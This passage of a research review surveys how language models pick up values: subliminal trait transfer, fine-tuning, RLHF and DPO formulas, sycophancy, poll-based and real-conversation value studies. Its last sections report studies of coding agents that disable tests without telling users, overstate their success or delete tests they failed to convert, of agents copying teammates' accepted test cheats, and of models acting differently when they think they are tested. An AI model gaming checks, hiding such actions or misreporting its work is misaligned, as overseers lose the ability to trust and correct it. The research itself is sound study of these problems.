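The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student started from different parameters, its $J$ would be different and the guarantee would no longer hold. The result covers only a small step and doesn't guarantee that the student will move far enough to show the trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the effect and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. A Qwen student trained on a Trump-loving teacher's output named Trump in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary output. Gemma showed a weaker effect and Ministral almost none. Some students even became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.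 On the whole, politicians passed to the student more strongly than animals, so the method can carry more than trivial preferences.

Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning is fragile. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of the added LoRA matrices and disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. A student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time when training and testing used the same prompt, but only 13% when testing omitted it, close to the original model's 9%.

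Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found an exception. In a model of 160 million parameters, the trait did pass to the student when they trained every parameter, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. They also tested teachers and students that did not share the same pretraining. For each pairing, the table shows how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student, and the median gain in those cases:

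| Teacher and student | Share of training runs | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually small without one. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a teacher model skilled at the task, but only when both came from the same base model. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its comparison model.

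The data also contains a sign of the trait that a reader would not notice. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's output with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. The new numbers still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in the 160-million-parameter models, but only 5% to 36% in four larger models. In the larger models, much of the signal must therefore lie in how the numbers depend on each other or on the prompt.

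Human writing is unlikely to affect a model in this way, because no person shares its parameters, but model-written examples could. A developer could remove every political statement from an older model's answers and still pass on some of that model's political leanings to a new model with the same base. The Olmo 3 team took its example answers from models in other families, which makes this less likely. However, Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, whose wording can still carry meaning that a filter misses.

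### How deep the change goes

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, most of them written by people. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people.

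If the same is true of values, training on demonstrations selects among positions that the model can already express. Some of the evidence fits this view. Training on WildChat made Llama neutral on immigration within the first tenth of the training, which is quick for learning a new outlook but not for learning to write like a cautious chatbot. Vetter and colleagues also produced misalignment in an ordinary assistant by strengthening a single existing feature, in one case raising the rate of misalignment to 62%.

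Graham and colleagues tested something close to this idea by putting five of their economics examples in a prompt instead of training on them. GPT-4.1's views moved in the same direction as they did with fine-tuning, so it already associated free-market economics with other conservative positions. But fine-tuning moved them further, especially towards extreme answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples four times each, but it does show that selecting an existing character can have large effects.

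The style of training examples can also affect a model's values. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote accurate advice on food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the facts but describing food as pure or contaminated. After a model was trained on this version, its score for challenging users with dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Part of the fall could be a side effect of fine-tuning in general, but a model can evidently pick up an attitude from examples whose factual claims are all correct.

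A superficial change might also be easy to undo. Ji and colleagues, who found that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, explain this with a theory that treats a model as a program for compressing its training data. Let $\gamma$ measure how much space a dataset takes up after compression, so that lower is better, and let $l$ be the amount of further training data relative to the alignment data. They derive, up to a constant factor,

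$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} \approx -k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}, \qquad k = \frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{align}}|}$$

Here $|D_{\text{pre}}|$ and $|D_{\text{align}}|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment data. Further training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data $k$ times as fast as it improves the fit to the pretraining data. For a model with 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 30 million tokens of demonstrations, $k$ is about 200,000. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on more examples of good behaviour also lost that behaviour faster at first when trained on bad examples.

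The theory has important weaknesses. It describes a model that compresses all the data together, whereas real training goes through the stages in order and can give a late example much more influence than an early one. It also measures only how well the model fits the text, and a model could get worse at predicting the exact wording of its old demonstrations but still refuse to blackmail anyone. A fast early loss of good behaviour could simply mean that a model that has changed more has more to lose.

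Tice and colleagues' models did not revert in this way, and other experiments found more persistence than the theory suggests. Bhatia and colleagues found that later preference training on common datasets hardly changed the positions models had learned from demonstrations. They also cite a 2026 post in which Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern in the safety training of Google's Gemini.

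Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question. If fine-tuning had only removed the safety training, the two should be harmful on the same questions. On 1,414 everyday questions, the correlation between their scores averaged 0.30, which means they shared about 9% of their variation. Models fine-tuned on different datasets also failed on different questions. Some of the original behaviour probably returns, but most of the pattern must come from other sources, including what the new examples taught.

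## Studies of human preference data

Preference data contains much less information than example answers, because it records only which answer a person liked better. What a model learns from these choices depends on the formulas used to train on them and on what the model was like before that training.

### From choices to a changed model

Most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

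$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

This formula turned a 70% chance of returning a wallet into a preference of 0.85. Likewise, if 70% of raters choose one answer over another, a reward model fits their choices best when it scores the more popular answer 0.85 higher.

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this process, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

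$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model at the start of this stage, usually already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The factor $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A four times as often as answer B, the reward for B is one unit higher, and $\beta$ is 1. Training multiplies B's weight relative to A by $e^{\beta}$, about 2.72, so B's probability rises from 20% to 2.72/(4 + 2.72), or about 40%. The model still gives A more often, although the raters preferred B. Doubling $\beta$ would raise B to 65%. But if B had started at 1%, a $\beta$ of 1 would raise it only to 2.7%. Preference training reweights the answers a model already gives, so an answer it would almost never give stays rare unless the reward difference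 or $\beta$ is large.

The older way to approximate this formula is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula instead:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO can therefore learn directly from the raters' choices.

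### The values a reward model starts with

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its scores may reflect that model's pretraining as well as the raters' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. They gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work with this question, a Gemma-based model had given its top scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, had scored "Freedom" highest.

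To measure the difference, the team used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever, and a psychologists' list of 263 words. Some of the words concern agency (individual goals and achievement) and others concern communion (relationships with other people). Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the models weren't simply favouring familiar words. Still, the ten top-scoring tokens for Llama-based models included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

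The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave to these words, both as finished assistants and straight after pretraining. Christian and colleagues also used the rearranged formula to ask what reward would turn a Gemma assistant into a Llama one. They weighted each token by how likely the models were to use it, because otherwise tokens that neither would ever output could dominate:

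$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

In this formula, $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token and $q$ is Llama's. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The team then trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma assistant, with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stayed roughly constant without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. The source of the comparisons made little difference. Even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between these models and one built on Qwen, which leaned further towards communion than Gemma did. Another team's reward models still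 had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a method designed to preserve the original model's language ability, which may also have preserved its leanings.

A starting model can therefore influence the result twice, through its own probabilities and through the reward model built from it. Suppose the raters' choices justify a one-unit preference for B, but the reward model's inherited lean towards A reduces this to half a unit. In the earlier example, B would then rise from 20% to 29% instead of 40%. Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with their reward models, so it is unknown how much of the lean reaches an assistant's longer answers.

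### Why common datasets barely change a model's positions

The reweighting formula also predicts when preference training will leave a value unchanged. If the chosen and rejected answers support immigration equally often, the data doesn't train a reward model to score support higher or lower, and the odds of the AI model supporting immigration rather than opposing it stay the same.

Bhatia and colleagues found roughly this with two popular datasets. One was HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers compared answers from early Anthropic models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other was UltraFeedback, which relies on AI feedback. They started from the models they had fine-tuned on demonstrations, and used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. Training on UltraFeedback changed the average probability of a supportive stance by these amounts:

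| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The researchers call such changes minimal. Most are small compared with the 0.38 shift that demonstrations had produced in one model on immigration, but SimPO's 0.27 shift on climate change is hard to call minimal. The team also classified the answers in the datasets and found that the chosen and rejected ones mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone and style.

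To find out whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, the researchers built a dataset with a wide gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Qwen2.5 72B wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always labeled as preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other.

The choice of algorithm now mattered greatly. When the preferred answers in the data supported immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO did not raise it. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, a position this model had rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, as the formula would predict for an answer with a low starting probability. PPO again had almost no effect.

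PPO and DPO have the same ideal result, so the difference probably comes from their settings and from how close each run gets to it. PPO moved the model further when the team weakened the penalty for departing from the starting version. SimPO stops moving the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a fixed margin, and changing the margin made little difference. A developer could therefore train two models on identical judgements, using different algorithms, and get different positions on immigration.

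### Which values the comparisons contain

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) tried to list the values in preference data directly. The researchers drew up seven categories from journals of philosophy and of science and technology studies, and five researchers labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand. Information seeking accounted for 37% and wisdom or knowledge for 31%. Duty, civility, empathy and well-being each accounted for between 6% and 10%, and justice and rights for 3%.

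A classifier trained on these labels then sorted the whole dataset. Wisdom or knowledge made up 33.8% of the chosen side and 33.7% of the rejected side, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. This match is weaker support than it appears for the finding that chosen and rejected answers express similar values, because the method makes a match likely. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical until the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, so in longer conversations it probably never reached that reply.

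The categories also reflect a conversation's topic more than the values expressed in the answer. A request to buy a slave was categorized under justice and rights, although the assistant replied only "Are you sure you want to do that?" A preferred answer may still be bad, because the rater only judged it better than one alternative. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the chosen reply suggested changing the definition of "woman".

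In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied seven datasets without using fixed categories. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features, to find how the answers differ and which differences predict the raters' choices. A few readable features explained most of what could be predicted. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while the raters of HH-RLHF prefer answers without them. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models and vote, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Reversing the labels on the harmful examples made a model trained on the Arena data considerably safer without reducing its general performance.

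So the average difference between chosen and rejected answers can be close to zero on immigration but large on whether to refuse a harmful request. The Arena result also shows that human preferences can conflict with what a developer wants. A person who votes against a refusal may just want an answer, but training on that vote affects how the model responds to every later user.

### Whose preferences count

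*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Only one person judged each prompt, and the data doesn't record who made which choice, so nobody can tell from it whether other people would have disagreed.

The Bradley–Terry model hides disagreement even when several people judge the same pair. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a loss, and 70% of people prefer a secular reply while 30% prefer one that draws on faith. As with the wallets, the secular reply gets the same score as if everyone mildly preferred it. If the starting model gives both replies equal probability, training with $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 70/30 split. Stronger training, with $\beta = 5$, hides the disagreement in the same way as a low temperature: the odds become $(7/3)^5$, or about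 69 to 1, and the secular reply appears almost 99% of the time.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recorded the backgrounds and values of 1,500 raters born in 75 countries. They rated answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations, many on controversial subjects. Almost all of them agreed that answers should be factual, but their opinions on whether an AI should reflect the user's own values were spread across the whole scale. Bhatia and colleagues later used some of the dataset's prompts as test questions.

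The ranking of the models depended on who was sampled. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Even random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone. When they drew all 100 from white Americans, average satisfaction in the US sample was higher than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off. No model would have suited a majority, since Americans chose even the most popular one only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others picked at random.

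PRISM's participants speak English and are disproportionately white, Western and educated. A larger and more varied group of raters would help, but only if the answers they compare differ in ways they care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare the problem to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

A study of representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India showed that people within each country vary widely in whether they prefer answers that express traditional or secular values, and answers that emphasise security or self-expression. But when a model produced sets of four answers to everyday requests in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

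Models learned a rater's values better when the answers being rated were deliberately varied. Researchers had GPT-4o play a rater with a consistent preference, such as for traditional values, and trained Llama models on its choices. When the answers came from PRISM's 21 models, the trained versions expressed the preferred values little more often than the originals. When a single model had written deliberately varied answers, the trained versions won 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the exact rates depend on what it counts as a traditional answer, but it used the same standard for every dataset.

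The team then released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons of varied answers, made by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts. A dataset like this shows where people disagree, but it doesn't determine what a single model should say to all of them.

### How a taste for agreement becomes flattery

Raters may also share a preference that nobody would choose as a principle. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants often told users what they wanted to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that they also found that raters in HH-RLHF were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models agree with users at the expense of truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew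 an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when ratings have this effect. Suppose that, in the earlier example, answer A corrects a user's false belief and answer B agrees with it. If the reward favours B by one unit, the model goes from agreeing 20% of the time to 40%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would change little, so confident knowledge offers some protection.

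Whether the reward favours agreement doesn't depend simply on how often raters prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, what counts is the average of the log-odds. Suppose ten agreeing answers each face the same correction. Raters prefer nine of them 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. The average is

$$\frac{9\ln(0.6/0.4)+\ln(0.01/0.99)}{10} \approx -0.09$$

so the reward slightly favours correction on average, although most agreeing answers win. Strong training could still increase agreement, because it favours the answers with the highest scores, and in this case those are the nine that agree.

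To test how often public reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

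Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question whether raters have a general taste for flattery at all, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. In tests, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

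| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or personal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or personal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in HH-RLHF it is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. But Arena users favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is where agreement does harm. The researchers suggest that people voting for their own favourite answer judge differently from people taking part in a study of diverse values. The team works at Meta, which produced Community Alignment, but the preference for agreement was still smallest in that dataset with two other AI graders.

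A weak preference can still matter after strong training. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 59% of the time, excluding ties. If agreement alone explained this preference, training with $\beta = 5$ would turn an even split between agreeing and disagreeing into about 85% agreement. Other qualities, such as politeness, probably explain part of the 59%, so the real effect should be smaller.

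Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim about the answer, even the base models shifted their answers towards it, and they generally gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. This deference must come from pretraining.

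Base models mostly did not give up a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every post-trained model showed this behaviour. It had already appeared after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Preference optimisation then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that human ratings alone teach models to give in.

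Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can reintroduce the problem. They picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and trained a small Llama model using judges told either to emphasise or to play down each value. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the judges emphasised these values than when they played them down. Emphasising randomly picked values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

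## What models say in surveys and what they do in use

A simple way to study a finished assistant's values is to give it an opinion poll and compare its answers with people's. Researchers also examine conversations with real users and records of models carrying out tasks, where what a model writes or does can have consequences.

### Comparing a model with a population

Two 2023 collections of poll questions made it common to compare models' answers with people's. OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, contains 1,498 questions from American polls, and GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, uses polls from many countries. With both, researchers compare the probability a model assigns to each option with the share of people who chose it.

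Poll options often have a natural order, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For a question with $N$ ordered options, OpinionQA's measure of similarity is

$$S = 1-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_M(k)-F_H(k)\right|$$

Here $F_M(k)$ is the model's total probability for the first $k$ options, and $F_H(k)$ is the share of people who chose one of them. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if the model puts all its probability on one end of the scale and all the people chose the other.

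This measure can make a model with no opinion look representative. Suppose a model picks among four options at random. One group splits 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% across the options, and another splits 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%. The model scores 0.97 for similarity to the first group, which is more divided, and 0.68 for the second.

On OpinionQA, base models leaned conservative, and models trained on human feedback were further left. Olmo 3's base model already leaned left on European policy statements, so the political lean of base models seems to vary with the model and the questions. On GlobalOpinionQA, a model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the language's speakers.

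### Countries and languages

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with real survey results on six cultural dimensions. The models gave similar answers for every country, mostly near the middle of the scale, and their answers differed markedly from the survey results. Suppose two countries score 30 and 50 on a 100-point scale and a model gives both of them 49. The model is nearly right about the second country only because that country is average. The study therefore also measured how far the models' answers for each country departed from the global average. Asking in a country's own language usually improved the match.

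Language also affects political answers. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. The test is an online questionnaire that uses people's responses to 62 statements to place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families and had 8 to 70 billion parameters.

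In all three families, larger models gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers. The smaller Aya model's answers varied widely by language and were right-wing and authoritarian in Turkish. The larger Aya model's answers were left-leaning and libertarian in nearly every language, although its Turkish answers were nearer the centre. English answers were among the most left-leaning and libertarian.

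These differences don't show that the models learned Turkish opinions from Turkish text, because the study had no results from the Turkish public for comparison. A model's weaker command of a language could also change its answers. Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a usable answer 29% of the time in Russian and 0.5% of the time in English.

### Summaries that change the values in a text

A model can also express values when nobody has asked for its opinion. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an early version of GPT-3 from 2021, before OpenAI had fine-tuned it extensively. The researchers asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures, then checked whether the values in the summaries differed from those in the original texts.

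When summarising texts, GPT-3 presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. It turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on gender stereotypes, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. More than 93% of the model's training text was in English, and the researchers think American sources dominated it. If those sources usually discuss gun laws as a question of liberty, a model that imitates them may do the same even when summarising a text with a different view.

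The values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO were better preserved. The researchers suggest that wording many countries have agreed on is harder to distort. However, such documents are also widely quoted online, so they may have appeared more often in GPT-3's training data. The study is a qualitative analysis of selected texts, so it shows that such changes happened but not how often. Nobody can repeat it exactly, because the original model no longer exists.

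### How much depends on the question

Röttger and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and the open model Mistral 7B with multiple-choice and open questions. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, the models often gave neutral answers or refused when the questions were multiple-choice, while their open answers expressed clearer positions and were more right-leaning and libertarian. Multiple-choice questions can therefore also miss opinions that a model would express in conversation.

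The order of the options matters as well. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found in 2024 that models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the models' answers became close to random. The models then seemed to represent whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers, as in the example above.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions that researchers often make when they survey models' cultural values: that a model's resemblance to a culture doesn't depend on the design of the test, that resemblance on a few issues predicts resemblance on others, and that a prompt can reliably make the model represent a chosen culture. The paper found significant limitations in surveys that rely on these assumptions. If a change of format makes a model resemble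 a different country, for example, the first resemblance is weak evidence of whose values the model learned.

Some findings hold when the wording changes. Gurgurov and colleagues tested the Aya models with 11 versions of the instruction that precedes each statement. The models' positions changed little between versions but differed substantially between languages. This is a limited test, because the statements themselves stayed the same and the models always had to choose from the same four options. Ceron and colleagues also reworded the statements, and the models they tested still mostly took the side favored in their training data.

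Different questionnaires also give broadly similar results. Hartmann and colleagues (2023), for example, found that ChatGPT's answers overlapped by more than 72% with the positions of Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands. The evidence that many assistants lean left is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any of them shares the outlook of a particular country.

### Values in real conversations

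Researchers can avoid the problems of poll questions by studying what models say to users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended on judgement as well as facts. Most of these were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The team defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seems to guide an answer. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and list the values. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, that counts as valuing personal agency. Suggesting that the user learn new skills counts as valuing professional growth. Human reviewers judged the lists accurate 98.8% of the time.

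The method found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers and 2,483 in users' messages. Claude expressed helpfulness most often, in 23.4% of conversations, and transparency in 17.4%. Neither was among the users' ten most common values. Six values were in the top ten for both, and the table shows the share of conversations in which each appeared:

| Value | Expressed by Claude | Expressed by users |
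|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 1.4% |

The percentages for Claude are higher partly because the team counted values that its answers only implied, whereas users had to state theirs. But Claude's values were also much more concentrated than users' values, and they mostly describe a competent professional. The persona selection model would predict this. A simpler explanation is that people use Claude for work, and almost any good answer to a work question will look helpful and thorough.

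Other values depended heavily on the subject. To find out which ones, the team compared the number of conversations in which a value and a task appeared together, $O$, with the number expected if they were unrelated, $E$:

$$r=\frac{O-E}{\sqrt{E(1-p_v)(1-p_t)}}$$

Here $p_v$ and $p_t$ are the overall shares for the value and the task. In a large sample, a value can be strongly associated with a task but rarely appear in it. In an invented example, 3,000 of 300,000 conversations ask for relationship advice, and Claude mentions healthy boundaries in 1,500 conversations overall. Chance alone would produce 15 conversations with both. If there were 150, $r$ would be about 35, far above the study's threshold of 4.33 for statistical significance, but Claude would have mentioned healthy boundaries in only 5% of the relationship conversations.

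In the real data, healthy boundaries were strongly associated with relationship advice, historical accuracy with controversial events, and human agency with the ethics of technology.

### Supporting and resisting users

Claude mostly went along with the values that users expressed. Huang and colleagues sorted its answers by how they treated those values:

| Claude's response | Share of all sampled conversations |
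|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |

The other 35.7% of conversations contained no clear user values. Excluding those, Claude supported the user's values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time. Strong resistance usually occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical material. For instance, when users seemed to value deception, Claude tended to express honesty and harm prevention.

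Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive conversations where the user had expressed one. This fell to 15.3% when Claude reframed the user's values and 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. The study doesn't separate good service, such as echoing a user who wants clear writing, from possible sycophancy, such as echoing one who wants reassurance about a bad decision.

The team also used conversations that showed rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", to find possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Each of those two values appeared in fewer than 0.16% of conversations.

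The study's main weakness is that a Claude model judged other Claude models. It may detect helpfulness more readily than other values because its own training emphasises helpfulness. The study also doesn't compare Claude with a base model or with human professionals answering the same requests, so it can't show how much of this pattern came from human writing.

### When statements and choices differ

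A model faces no trade-off when it tells a user to be honest. In the ship dispatch experiments, training greatly changed which crews models chose, but their answers in conversation about the Charter stayed similar. Finished assistants can also act against principles they have expressed. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

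Such contradictions occur in real work too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent avoiding oversight, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent exaggerating its success. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test, then disabled it without telling the user. In another session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. These agents could evidently represent the rule or the facts correctly, but they did not act or report accordingly.

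Models' behavior in tests doesn't always match their behavior in use either. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

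The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what a test was measuring. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. Correct and wrong descriptions had opposite effects. A model that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning it would heed elsewhere. Researchers can therefore mistake a misunderstanding of the task for a bad value.

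### How cheating spreads among agents

Other agents' behaviour can also affect whether a model follows a rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for instance, it added a line that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

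Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Once an agent could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it cheated 94% of the time. Agents that saw only honest work cheated 4% of the time. These percentages come from separate sessions of the same model, with no training between them.

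Accepted cheats were probably more common on problems where cheating was easy, which could account for part of the difference. To rule this out, Vaid wrote the shared record in advance in later experiments and varied what it contained. The effect remained large:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
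| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% cheating rate is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because team agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were told the same thing in another experiment, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no example to copy. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and weren't told this.

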